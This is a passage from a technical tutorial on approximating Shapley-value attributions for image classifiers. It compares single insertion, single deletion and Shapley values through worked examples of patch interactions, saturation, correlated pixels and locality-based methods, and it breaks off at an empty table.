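For a single player, m({i}) is just its single-insertion score. For a pair, it is whatever the two add together beyond what they add separately:

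$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The term for three players is their joint score minus their single and pairwise terms. For larger groups, the terms of all smaller groups within them are subtracted in the same way. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. They are the weights on the artificial games in the uniqueness proof, where the axioms forced the members of T to split the payoff equally.

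In the three-patch image, the single terms are 0.4 for each ear (A and B) and 0.1 for the muzzle (C). The two ears have an interaction of −0.3 because the second ear mostly repeats the evidence of the first. Each ear has an interaction of +0.1 with the muzzle. These six terms add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is the full score, so the three-way term is zero.

The Shapley value and the two one-pass scores treat the same terms differently:

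$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|},\qquad \text{insertion}_i = m(\{i\}),\qquad \text{deletion}_i = \sum_{T\ni i} m(T)$$

Single insertion ignores every interaction because it shows each player alone. Single deletion gives a player the full value of every interaction it takes part in, because hiding one member removes the whole term. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so patch A gets 0.4 − 0.3/2 + 0.1/2 = 0.3.

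| Patch | Single insertion | Single deletion | Mean of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ear) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B (ear) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C (muzzle) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Single deletion even gets the ranking wrong. It puts the muzzle first, because hiding one ear leaves the other to do its job.

If every interaction term is zero, all the columns have the same values. This is why so many fast methods work on linear models. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross prove in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that single deletion (which they call occlusion), integrated gradients, gradient × input and one other method all return exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to it,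 and needs only one backward pass for all the pixels. On non-linear models, the methods give different values.

The interactions have to vanish in the score that the analyst is explaining. Suppose two patches each add 2 to a logit that starts at −4. The logit is additive, and each patch gets a credit of 2. But the corresponding probability is not additive. It is 0.02 with neither patch, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so single insertion gives each patch 0.10, single deletion gives each 0.38, and the Shapley value is 0.24. A hard threshold is even worse, and is what made computing exact Shapley values for additive classifiers #P-complete in the analysis by Bassan and colleagues.

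An analyst can test for interactions by running both the insertion and deletion passes. In an additive game, each player's insertion and deletion scores are equal, so a difference such as 0.4 against 0.2 for patch A proves that interactions exist. Equal scores don't rule them out, because positive and negative interaction terms can cancel.

### Averaging insertion and deletion

The mean column in the table matches the Shapley values exactly, and not by luck. Averaging the two scores counts each single term once and each larger term at half its value:

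$$\tfrac12(\text{insertion}_i+\text{deletion}_i) = m(\{i\}) + \tfrac12\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge 2} m(T)$$

For a pair, half is the correct share. The mean is therefore exact whenever the value function has no interactions among three or more players, however strong the pairwise ones are. It takes 2n + 2 evaluations, or 394 for 196 patches. (For three patches that comes to eight, which is every coalition there is, so the example saves nothing. The saving starts with four patches.)

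With only pairwise interactions, a patch's average marginal contribution changes linearly with the size of the coalition it joins. Patch A's was 0.4 for an empty coalition, 0.3 for a coalition of one and 0.2 for a coalition of two. The change is linear because a random coalition of k other players includes any particular partner with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected effect of each pairwise term grows in proportion to k. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all coalition sizes, which equals the average of the first and last because they lie on a straight line. Sampling methods that pair an order with its reverse use the same fact.

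Three-way interactions bend the line. Change the score of the full image from 0.8 to 0.95 and leave the other seven scores alone. The three-way term is now 0.15, and each patch's Shapley value rises by a third of it:

| Patch | Single insertion | Single deletion | Mean of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ear) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| B (ear) | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
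| C (muzzle) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.025 | 0.95 |

The mean is too high by 0.025 for every patch, because it gives each of them half of the three-way term instead of a third. In general its error is

$$\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge3}\Bigl(\frac12-\frac1{|T|}\Bigr)m(T)$$

so a three-way term enters the error at one sixth of its size, a four-way term at a quarter, and a very large group at nearly half.

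Shapley values must add up to v(N) − v(∅), which the analyst has already measured, so a mismatch reveals an error without further model runs. Here the means overshoot that total by 0.075. Chen and colleagues describe a standard repair, which is to divide the gap equally among the players, and note that it always brings a set of estimates closer to the true Shapley values in Euclidean distance. In this example, subtracting 0.025 from each patch's value makes the answer exact, but only because the three-way term involves every patch in the image. If the same three patches sat in a grid of 196, the repair would subtract about 0.0004 from every patch's value and leave the error of 0.025 on each of the three almost unchanged.

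### Many small interactions

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, where 0 means a right angle. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, this is about 0.04. This geometric fact alone does not show that each pixel's effect in a large image is nearly separate from the others'.

Two pixels can interact in a model even though their axes are perpendicular. The axes of any two pixels are at exactly 90 degrees, whether the image has two pixels or 784. The function x₁x₂ still has an interaction, because the effect of changing x₁ depends on the value of x₂.

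A better version of the argument looks inside the network, where each patch becomes a vector and the network adds vectors together. Here is a model in which near-orthogonality really does control the interactions. Give each patch a random vector uᵢ of length 1, and let the score of a coalition be the squared length of the sum of its vectors. Expanding the square gives m({i}) = 1 and m({i, j}) = 2uᵢ·uⱼ, with no larger terms, so

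$$\phi_i = 1 + \sum_{j\ne i} u_i\cdot u_j$$

If the vectors were exactly orthogonal, the game would be additive. With 196 patches and vectors of 768 dimensions, a common width in vision transformers, each overlap uᵢ·uⱼ is typically only about 0.036, but each patch has 195 of them, and their sum is typically about √(195/768), or 0.5. The single-insertion score is then off by about half of the patch's own effect. Reducing this error to 5% would take about 78,000 dimensions. The error grows with the ratio of players to dimensions, so adding more pixels makes it worse.

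The same accumulation occurs whatever the source of the interactions. Single insertion misses half of each of a patch's 195 pairwise terms. If the terms are typically of size e, the score is off by 97.5e when they all have the same sign, and by about 7e (half of √195 times e) when the signs are random and most of the error cancels. Even the smaller error can exceed a patch's average credit. When 196 patches share a total of 1, the average credit is 0.005, and random interactions of size 0.001 shift a patch's score by about 0.007.

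Interactions between patches can be too small to detect individually but together cause large errors in attribution. As an extreme case, suppose the score is the fraction of all pairs of patches that are visible, so that showing half of the patches gives a score of about a quarter. Each of the 19,110 pairs contributes about 0.00005, too little for an experiment on one pair to detect. Yet every single-insertion score is zero, while every Shapley value is 1/196. Single deletion gives 2/196, twice the correct value, and averaging the insertion and deletion scores gives the correct value.

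Photographs and trained networks aren't random either. Two patches of the same fur tend to carry the same evidence, which pushes their interactions towards the same sign. When the interactions share a sign, the larger figure applies.

### Where large numbers do help

Having many players makes a total easier to predict. The total weight of a large random group is roughly normally distributed, even if the individual weights are not, provided that no small group of weights dominates. *A linear approximation method for the Shapley value* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2008) uses this to approximate Shapley values in weighted voting games, where each player i has a weight wᵢ and a coalition scores 1 if its total weight reaches a quota q and 0 otherwise.

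A player makes a difference only to coalitions that would lose without it and win with it, which are those with a total of at least q − wᵢ but less than q. Computing the exact value means counting these coalitions, and the problem is #P-complete. Fatima and colleagues go through the coalition sizes instead. If the players' weights have mean μ and variance ν, the total weight W of a random coalition of X players is roughly normal with mean Xμ and variance Xν. The probability that player i makes the difference is the area under this bell curve between q − wᵢ and q, and the approximate Shapley value is the average over sizes:

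$$\phi_i \approx \frac1n\sum_{X=0}^{n-1}\Pr\bigl(q-w_i\le W_X<q\bigr)$$

One group of their test games had 20 players with a mean weight of 21.1, a variance of 1 and quotas from 220 upwards. With a quota of 220, ten average players weigh 211 and lose, while eleven weigh 232 and win. An average player therefore turns a losing coalition into a winning one if it arrives eleventh, and almost never otherwise. The formula gives this a probability of 0.998 when ten players are already present (X = 10), about 0.001 at X = 9 and close to zero elsewhere. The Shapley value is the average over the 20 equally likely positions, which is about 0.05.

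This game is far from additive. No player wins alone, so every single-insertion score is 0. Any 19 of the 20 players win, so every single-deletion score is also 0, as is the mean of the two. The normal approximation still works because it only requires the coalition to affect the outcome through a sum of many small parts, even if the players' contributions aren't separate.

The calculation needs one area per coalition size, so its running time is linear in n for one player and quadratic for all of them. With 20 players, it computes 400 areas instead of evaluating about a million coalitions. The method draws no samples and always returns the same answer, although Fatima and colleagues call it randomised.

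They prove that the absolute error is at most of order 1/√n, which can be large relative to the Shapley values themselves. The values in a voting game add up to 1, so their average is 1/n. For 100 players, the average is 0.01, while 1/√n is 0.1. They also cite a proof that no fast algorithm can keep the approximation within a constant factor of the true value unless P = NP.

In the experiments, with 20 to 70 players, the average percentage error was never higher than that of an older linear-time method by Guillermo Owen. The error fell as the number of players or the quota grew, and was lowest for players close to the mean weight. But the tests were easy because the players' weights typically differed from the mean by 6% or less (the mean ranged from 20 to 100, and the variance from 1 to 1.5). For the quota of 220, giving every player 1/20 would also have been nearly right.

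### Extending the approximation to neural networks

A voting game resembles a single unit of a neural network, which adds weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function to the sum. In 2019, Ancona and colleagues built on this resemblance in Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP).

DASP uses a zero baseline, so a hidden pixel contributes nothing to the weighted sums in the first layer. For a unit with weights wᵢ, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the N products xᵢwᵢ, where N is the number of pixels. If k random pixels are visible, the unit's sum is roughly normal:

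$$Z \sim \mathcal N\Bigl(k\mu,\; k\sigma^2\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}\Bigr)$$

The last fraction, which the voting method leaves out, accounts for each pixel appearing at most once. When every pixel is visible, only one sum is possible, and the formula correctly gives a variance of zero.

The algorithm then passes a mean and a variance through the network instead of a single number. A linear layer transforms both by simple formulas. For a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, there is an exact formula for the mean and variance of the output when the input is normal. The average output depends on the input's variance as well as its mean. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is about 0.4, while feeding in the mean alone would give 0. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, need a further approximation because the maximum of normal variables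 isn't normal.

To score pixel i at coalition size k, DASP computes the statistics of the other pixels and propagates them to the output. It then repeats the propagation with pixel i's own products added to the first-layer means. The difference between the two output means estimates the pixel's average marginal contribution at that size, and averaging these estimates over coalition sizes gives its approximate Shapley value.

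Doing this for every pixel and every size takes a number of network evaluations proportional to N². For 784 pixels, there are about 615,000 combinations of pixel and size. Ancona and colleagues test only K evenly spaced sizes, which for K = 10 leaves 7,840 combinations. A few sizes may be enough because, when the order of the interactions is limited, so is how much the curve of average contribution against k can bend. Pairwise interactions give the straight line described earlier, and three-way interactions give a quadratic curve.

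DASP's weak point is another independence assumption. When it passes variances through a linear layer, it treats the incoming values as independent, but units in the same layer depend on the same pixels, so their values are correlated. If the next layer subtracts the outputs of two identical units, the true difference is always zero. But if each output has variance σ², DASP gives the difference a variance of 2σ², which after a ReLU becomes an average output of about 0.56σ instead of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore class DASP as biased, meaning that, unlike sampling, it doesn't converge on the exact values however much computation it gets.

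Ancona and colleagues tested how much the bias matters in practice on three networks. The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. That was few enough to compute exact values for 100 patients' records, at 262,144 evaluations per record. The second searched 200-letter DNA sequences for patterns, and the third was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits. For the second and third networks, they used long runs of random sampling as the reference. Sampling for the 50 digit images took about four hours and 6 million evaluations.

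They compared the methods by root mean squared error and by how well each reproduced the feature ranking. DASP approximated the Shapley values better than single deletion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network), even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Random sampling needed many more evaluations to match its accuracy. They report the errors only as curves, without numerical values, and offer no guarantee for other networks. DASP also needs access to the weights and a suitable formula for every type of layer.

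Single deletion is the closest tested method to the one-pass ranking an analyst might use. On the digits, it overestimated the importance of some areas and underestimated that of others compared with DASP, even though the network was small and the images were simple.

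## Where does the independence assumption fail?

Two patches of an image may carry the same evidence, they may provide evidence only in combination, or one may cancel the other's evidence. A class probability that is already close to 1 can also barely rise when more evidence is added. Each of these four situations causes a recognisable error in the one-pass scores.

### Patches that repeat one another

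Suppose any one of n patches is enough for the full score, so v(S) is 1 for every nonempty coalition and 0 for the empty one. A zebra's flank comes close to this, since every piece of it shows stripes. Showing one patch raises the score from 0 to 1, so single insertion gives each patch 1. Hiding one patch changes nothing, so single deletion gives each patch 0. In a random order, only the first patch adds anything, and each patch is equally likely to come first, so each patch's Shapley value is 1/n.

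With 20 patches, the insertion scores add up to 20, the deletion scores to 0 and the Shapley values to 1. The mean of insertion and deletion is 1/2 for every patch, which is right for two patches but ten times too high for 20. Interaction terms among three or more patches cause this error. In this game, every group of patches has a term as large as the score itself, +1 if the group has an odd number of patches and −1 if it has an even number, so 20 patches produce more than a million terms.

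Training encourages redundancy. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) suggests that objects in real scenes are often partly hidden, so a well-trained network learns to classify an image from whatever local evidence remains visible. If a network can recognise a zebra from either half of its flank, hiding one half will barely change its output.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, measure redundancy by treating two patches as a single player. They take the Shapley value of the merged player and subtract the Shapley value of each patch in a game without the other. In the three-patch cat image, the merged ears have a Shapley value of 0.6, and each ear has 0.45 in a game with only the muzzle. The interaction is 0.6 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.3, the same as the pairwise term found earlier.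 If two patches are perfect copies, the merged player is worth no more than either one alone, so the interaction is the negative of one patch's value.

### Patches that need one another

Now suppose the score is 1 only when all n patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. Single insertion gives each patch 0, because showing one patch alone leaves the score at 0. Single deletion gives each patch 1, because hiding any patch drops the score from 1 to 0. Only the last patch added in an order raises the score, so each patch's Shapley value is again 1/n, while the mean of its insertion and deletion values is again 1/2. This game has just one interaction term, m(N) = 1.

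All n patches tie in both games, so a one-pass ranking would still be correct. It fails once the image contains anything else. Suppose a group of ten patches is worth 0.6 in total, and an ear adds 0.1 in every context:

| Patch | Single insertion | Single deletion | Mean of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of the ten, if any one suffices | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
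| One of the ten, if the score needs all ten | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The ear has the highest Shapley value in the image, but insertion ranks it last if the ten patches are redundant, and deletion ranks it last if they are jointly necessary. The mean ranks it last in both cases.

Redundancy and necessity can also occur together. Suppose the patches are two eyes and two ears, and the score is 1 when at least one eye and at least one ear are visible, and 0 otherwise. Every insertion score is 0 because no patch raises the score alone. Every deletion score is also 0 because removing one eye or ear leaves the other visible. The Shapley value of each patch is 1/4. The insertion and deletion scores are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the interaction. The only sign of it is that each set of scores sums to 0, while the total to explain is 1.

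Yamauchi and colleagues show how joint evidence can arise in an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it. They trained a detector on images of which 70% had a square marker just outside the upper-right corner of the object's box, and the detector came to rely on both the object and the marker. For one aeroplane, two standard heatmap methods highlighted only the marker and another highlighted nearly the whole box. A search that scored patches in combination identified both cues. In another example, an ordinary detector mistook a dog for a bird, partly because of the sky. These two examples don't show how common such cases are. The score also adds interactions, because it takes the best match among all the boxes the detector proposes, and a maximum isn't additive even if every box's score is.

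Models that compare images with captions depend on joint evidence by design. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use SigLIP-2, which scores how well a caption fits an image. They point out that values for individual patches and words don't capture the interactions between the two. In a simplified version, each patch and word has a vector, and the score is the dot product of the summed patch vectors and the summed word vectors. If hiding a patch or word sets its vector to zero, the score is the sum of the dot products of all visible patch–word pairs. Single insertion then gives every patch and word a value of 0, because each has nothing to match on its own. The Shapley values are correct totals, but you can't tell from them which patch goes with the word "dog".

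### Patches that oppose one another

If one patch adds 0.5 in every context and another subtracts 0.5, they cancel in the total but don't interact, and one pass scores both correctly. The problem arises when one patch switches off the effect of another. Suppose patch A alone scores 1, patch B alone scores 0, and the two together score 0:

| Patch | Single insertion | Single deletion | Shapley value |
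|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B (cancels A) | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

Insertion misses B, and deletion misses A.

Exact Shapley values can also hide the fact that two patches cancel each other. If each patch scores 1 alone but the two together score 0, insertion gives each patch 1, deletion gives each −1, and each patch's Shapley value is 0. A heatmap would leave both patches blank, like patches the network ignores.

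The sign of an interaction doesn't identify its cause. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) study small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier, and describe changed pixels as cooperating when their interaction is positive and conflicting when it is negative. But the cat's two ears have an interaction of −0.3 without conflicting, because together they score 0.5, more than the 0.4 that either scores alone. In the game where B cancels A, the interaction is −1 and the joint score is lower than A's own. An analyst has to look at the scores to tell the two cases apart.

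### Probabilities near 1

Suppose three patches each add 4 to a logit that starts at −4:

| Patches visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

The game is additive on the logit scale, so every method gives each of the three patches a value of 4. On the probability scale, single insertion gives each patch 0.482, single deletion gives 0.018, and the Shapley value is 0.327. A deletion map would be almost blank, although each patch supplies a third of the evidence.

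Testing pairs of patches on the blank image doesn't reveal that the independence assumption fails. The pairwise term is 0.982 − 0.500 − 0.500 + 0.018 = 0, so any two patches seem independent. But the three-way term is −0.464, because two patches already raise the probability to 0.982 and the third can add very little.

Switching from probabilities to logits can also create interactions between patches. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with no patches, 0.4 with either of two patches alone and 0.7 with both. Each patch adds 0.3 whether or not the other is present, so the probability is additive. The corresponding logits are about −2.20, −0.41 and 0.85, so single insertion gives each patch 1.79 and single deletion gives each 1.25.

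Researchers who measure interactions often use the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can keep rising as p approaches 1. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two raw logits, so they are additive if the logits are. With a thousand classes, they are the chosen class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' logits. That logarithm is generally not additive, so log odds remove the ceiling on probability but not every interaction that the output scale creates.

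### Pixels that predict one another

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so hiding one pixel removes little information while its neighbours are still visible. The attribution reflects this if the analyst fills hidden pixels with values that fit the visible ones (the conditional value function), but not if the analyst fills them independently of the visible ones (the interventional, or marginal, value function).

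Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). Both pixels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Seeing x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.9, so the conditional scores are 0 with neither pixel visible, 1 with only x₁, 0.9 with only x₂, and 1 with both.

| Value function | Pixel | Single insertion | Single deletion | Shapley value |
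|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | x₁ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Conditional | x₂ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Interventional | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is linear, but the conditional game has an interaction of −0.9, the negative of the correlation. In a patch of clear sky with k pixels that predict one another perfectly, the conditional game becomes the redundancy game, in which each pixel gets 1/k of the credit even if the network uses only one of them.

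The case for the interventional version is that it shows which pixels the network uses. Chen and colleagues describe it as intervening on the numbers fed to the program rather than on the things those numbers represent. Suppose a "car" classifier uses only the car's pixels, not the road's. The interventional version gives the road no credit, but the conditional version gives it some because a visible road makes a car more likely in the hidden part of the picture. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the road as a shortcut therefore needs the interventional version.

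The conditional version is useful because it shows what can be inferred about the prediction from the visible pixels, using only plausible images. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may suit an auditor checking whether a model depends on a protected characteristic, such as gender, through correlated features. A model that never receives the characteristic can still base its predictions on a close substitute, and conditional values spread credit across the whole correlated group.

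Both versions satisfy Shapley's axioms, but the null-player axiom applies to the game rather than to the network. Under the conditional version, a pixel that the network ignores isn't a null player, because knowing its value changes the expected output. Researchers disagree about which version is better. Some recommend a third approach based on a causal graph, but Chen and colleagues note that the graph is almost never known, and they endorse both standard versions for different purposes.

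The interventional v(S) is also easier to estimate, because a random sample of real images gives an unbiased estimate. The conditional version needs images that match all the visible pixels, and a dataset of photographs will rarely contain any besides the original. Chen and colleagues favour either filling in the hidden part many times with a generative model or training a surrogate network to predict the original network's average output directly from a masked image. The surrogate is simpler to train and needs only one run per coalition. Both methods depend on a second trained model, whose error is hard to check because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

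### Images unlike the training data

The interventional version produces collages of unrelated photographs, and a fixed baseline produces pictures with grey squares. The network's training data may contain nothing like either. A lower score could then mean that the hidden patch contained evidence, or only that the altered picture is unlike the training images.

Suppose each visible patch i adds aᵢ to the score, but the score drops by a penalty p whenever any patch is grey. Single insertion gives aᵢ, because the penalty applies both before and after the patch appears. Single deletion gives aᵢ + p, because hiding one patch triggers the whole penalty. The Shapley value is aᵢ + p/n, where n is the number of patches. With 196 patches, an average aᵢ of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.05, the average deletion score is 0.055 and the average Shapley value is about 0.0053.

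The penalty for unfamiliar masked images works exactly like a joint-necessity game, because the score recovers only when every patch is visible. An analyst could mistake this interaction for evidence that the network combines information from the whole image. Training the original network on masked images would make them familiar, but this doesn't help explain an existing network.

### Measured interactions

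Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how the interaction between two patches varies with the amount of the image that is visible around them. For patches i and j and a visible set S, they computed how much the presence of j changes the marginal contribution of i:

$$\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

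They averaged this over sets S of a given size, took the absolute value, and then averaged over pairs and images. Their tests included convolutional networks such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, and five vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT and Swin). Interactions were typically strong when less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and much weaker when about half were. This pattern appeared by the tenth round of training and persisted.

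One-pass scores could be inaccurate if interactions are strongest at the two ends, when few or nearly all of the other patches are visible. When the number of other visible patches rises from k to k + 1, patch i's average marginal contribution changes by its average interaction with the other patches at size k. The contribution may therefore change fastest at the ends, where single insertion and single deletion measure it. For example, suppose one of ten patches adds 0.5 when no others are visible, 0.1 when between one and eight are, and 0.3 when all nine are. The mean of insertion and deletion is 0.4, but the Shapley value is 0.16.

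The measurements don't show how large this error is in practice. Deng and colleagues scaled each curve by its own average, so the curves show the relative strength of interactions at different sizes but not their strength compared with a patch's own effect. A patch's interactions can also have opposite signs and cancel. The dip in the middle may partly reflect averaging, because many more sets contain half of the patches than contain almost none or almost all of them, and positive and negative interactions can cancel across those sets. Individual half-masked images could still have strong interactions.

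Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, counted interactions among larger groups. Their image classifiers were VGG-16 and three ResNets, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They divided an early layer's output into a 5 × 5 grid and used the ten most active blocks as players and the log odds of the correct class as the score. They fitted two types of term to the scores of all 1,024 masked versions of each image. An AND term counts when every block in a group is visible, and an OR term counts when at least one is.

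This vocabulary suits the failures described above, because redundancy among ten patches takes 1,023 ordinary interaction terms but only one OR term. It also shows what each pass gets wrong. If aᵢ is the sum of patch i's single-patch terms, and I_AND(T) and I_OR(T) are the terms for a group T, then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{insertion}_i&=a_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge2} I_{\text{OR}}(T)\\ \text{deletion}_i&=a_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge2} I_{\text{AND}}(T)\\ \phi_i&=a_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge2}\frac{I_{\text{AND}}(T)+I_{\text{OR}}(T)}{|T|}\end{aligned}$$

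Insertion counts each OR term in full for every member and misses the AND terms. Deletion does the opposite.

Few of the 2,048 possible terms were large. Across all the models tested, including language models and a network for 3D shapes, the average number of salient terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 largest terms reproduced the scores of all the masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

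### Are the interactions few enough for cheap methods?

These counts support a common defence of fast methods. As *SPEX* (2025) states it, value functions based on deep learning are sparse (only a few interaction terms are large) and of low degree (the large terms involve only a few players). If both properties hold, an algorithm might find the large terms with a modest number of model runs and compute the Shapley values from them.

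Zhang and colleagues give strong evidence for sparsity within their setup, but the setup makes sparsity easier to find. Their fitting procedure minimises the sum of absolute effects while reproducing the scores within a tolerance, which favours sparse answers. The other 15 blocks always stay visible, so even the "empty" coalition shows 60% of the grid, and the results don't cover nearly blank images. They also found the terms by evaluating every coalition, which already gives the exact Shapley values without relying on sparsity.

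The number of salient terms also has a proven upper bound, provided the average score with k patches visible meets two conditions. The average must rise with k, and its slope must not change by more than a constant divided by n from one step to the next. The grey-square penalty can break the second condition, because the average score jumps by an extra p when the last patch appears. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* describes an earlier set of conditions, which also requires that the network's confidence not fall sharply on masked images. Both guarantees therefore depend on how well the network handles masked images.

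The evidence for low degree is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of a dataset. The copies shared more than 70% of the effect of single-patch terms but only about a third of the effect of six-patch terms, so larger interactions were more specific to the training data. Larger interactions also grew stronger as the network began to overfit.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, provide a more direct test. They used a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, with a 4 × 4 grid of patches as players, and computed the exact Shapley values from all 65,536 coalitions. They then compared estimation methods that model different interactions. One of them, FFD-RD, treats every interaction among five or more players as zero. The table gives the mean squared error for the transformer and for a tree-based model of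 real-estate data, from a comparison with budgets of about 1,700 evaluations. (FFD-RD has a fixed budget of its own.)

| Method | Terms it fits | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Tree model, 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | single players | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| PolySHAP-3 | all groups of up to three | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FFD-RD | groups of up to four | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
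| OddSHAP | selected groups, including larger ones | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Fitting all groups of up to three players reduced the error about a thousandfold for the tree model but not at all for the transformer, where FFD-RD was about 15 times worse than the method with no interaction terms. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among five or more players are largely negligible in tree models but remain strong in deep networks. A separate estimate of the size of the higher-order terms supported this.

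OddSHAP's results are more encouraging for sparsity. With 10,000 evaluations and roughly 1,000 selected interactions, its squared error was at least six times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every model compared, though adding too many interactions made the estimates worse. For 16 patches, 1,000 terms is about 3% of the 32,768 groups OddSHAP can choose from, so a small fraction of the terms captures much of what matters. But 10,000 evaluations is already 15% of all coalitions of 16 patches, and an image with 196 patches has 2.3 billion groups of five alone.

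Searching so many groups requires a shortcut. *H-Sets* (2026) starts with a pixel, uses second derivatives of the class score to find others that interact strongly with it, and merges the pairs into larger sets. The method assumes that every subset of an interacting set also interacts. This assumption can fail when the derivatives come from a single image. In the three-patch example with a probability of 0.9997, if each patch fades in from 0 to 1, the second derivative for any pair is only about −0.005 at the full image. A search with a threshold of 0.01 would discard all three pairs and miss the three-way term of −0.464.

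Random sampling can estimate interactions without this assumption, but the number of evaluations needed grows quickly with the size of the group. Thies and colleagues analyse a standard sampling estimator and show that, in a game with n players, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n for pairs and n² for groups of three. For larger games, they recommend using the estimator to correct a fitted model of the interactions only when the number of evaluations is far above n for pairs or n² for groups of three. With 196 patches, that means far more than 196 and 38,416 evaluations, respectively.

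## What is gained by assuming that only nearby pixels interact?

A 14 × 14 grid of patches contains 2.3 billion groups of five, but only 3,782 groups of any size fit inside a patch and its four direct neighbours. If no other groups interact, the scores of these groups and of the blank image determine every Shapley value exactly. Computing those scores takes about four seconds at 1,000 model evaluations per second.

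### Credit within a neighbourhood

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed two methods that rely on locality. Both methods treat an image as a grid in which each pixel is linked to the pixels above, below, left and right of it. The k-neighbourhood of pixel i, written Nₖ(i), contains every pixel within k steps of i, including i itself. Away from the image's edges, it has 2k² + 2k + 1 pixels, which is five for k = 1 and 13 for k = 2.

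L-Shapley (the L stands for "local") gives pixel i its Shapley value in a smaller game, whose only players are the pixels in its neighbourhood. Everything else stays masked. With b pixels in the neighbourhood,

$$\hat\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N_k(i)\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(b-|S|-1)!}{b!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]=\sum_{T\ni i,\;T\subseteq N_k(i)}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The second form shows that L-Shapley leaves out every interaction between i and a pixel outside its neighbourhood. With k = 0 the formula is single insertion, and when k is large enough for the neighbourhood to cover the whole image, it is the exact Shapley value.

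| k | Patches in the neighbourhood | Coalitions per neighbourhood | Evaluations for 196 patches | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 197 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 | 5 | 32 | 3,783 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 13 | 8,192 | up to 1.6 million | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 25 | 33,554,432 | up to 6.6 billion | 76 days |

The computation grows linearly with the number of patches, n, and exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. Adding one patch to every neighbourhood therefore doubles the computation, which is roughly the effect of doubling n.

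The count for k = 1 is lower than 32 × 196 because adjacent neighbourhoods share coalitions. Away from the edges, there are 23 distinct coalitions for each patch in the grid: one single patch, six pairs, ten triples, five groups of four and one group of five. (Chen, Song and colleagues give a formula of 2 to the power 4k² evaluations per pixel, which is 16 for k = 1 and 65,536 for k = 2. The first figure is a little too low, and the second is at least eight times too high.)

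A larger neighbourhood doesn't always give a better answer. Put the three patches of the cat image in a row, with the muzzle (C) between the two ears (A and B), so that the ears are two steps apart:

| Patch | k = 0 (single insertion) | k = 1 | k = 2 (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|
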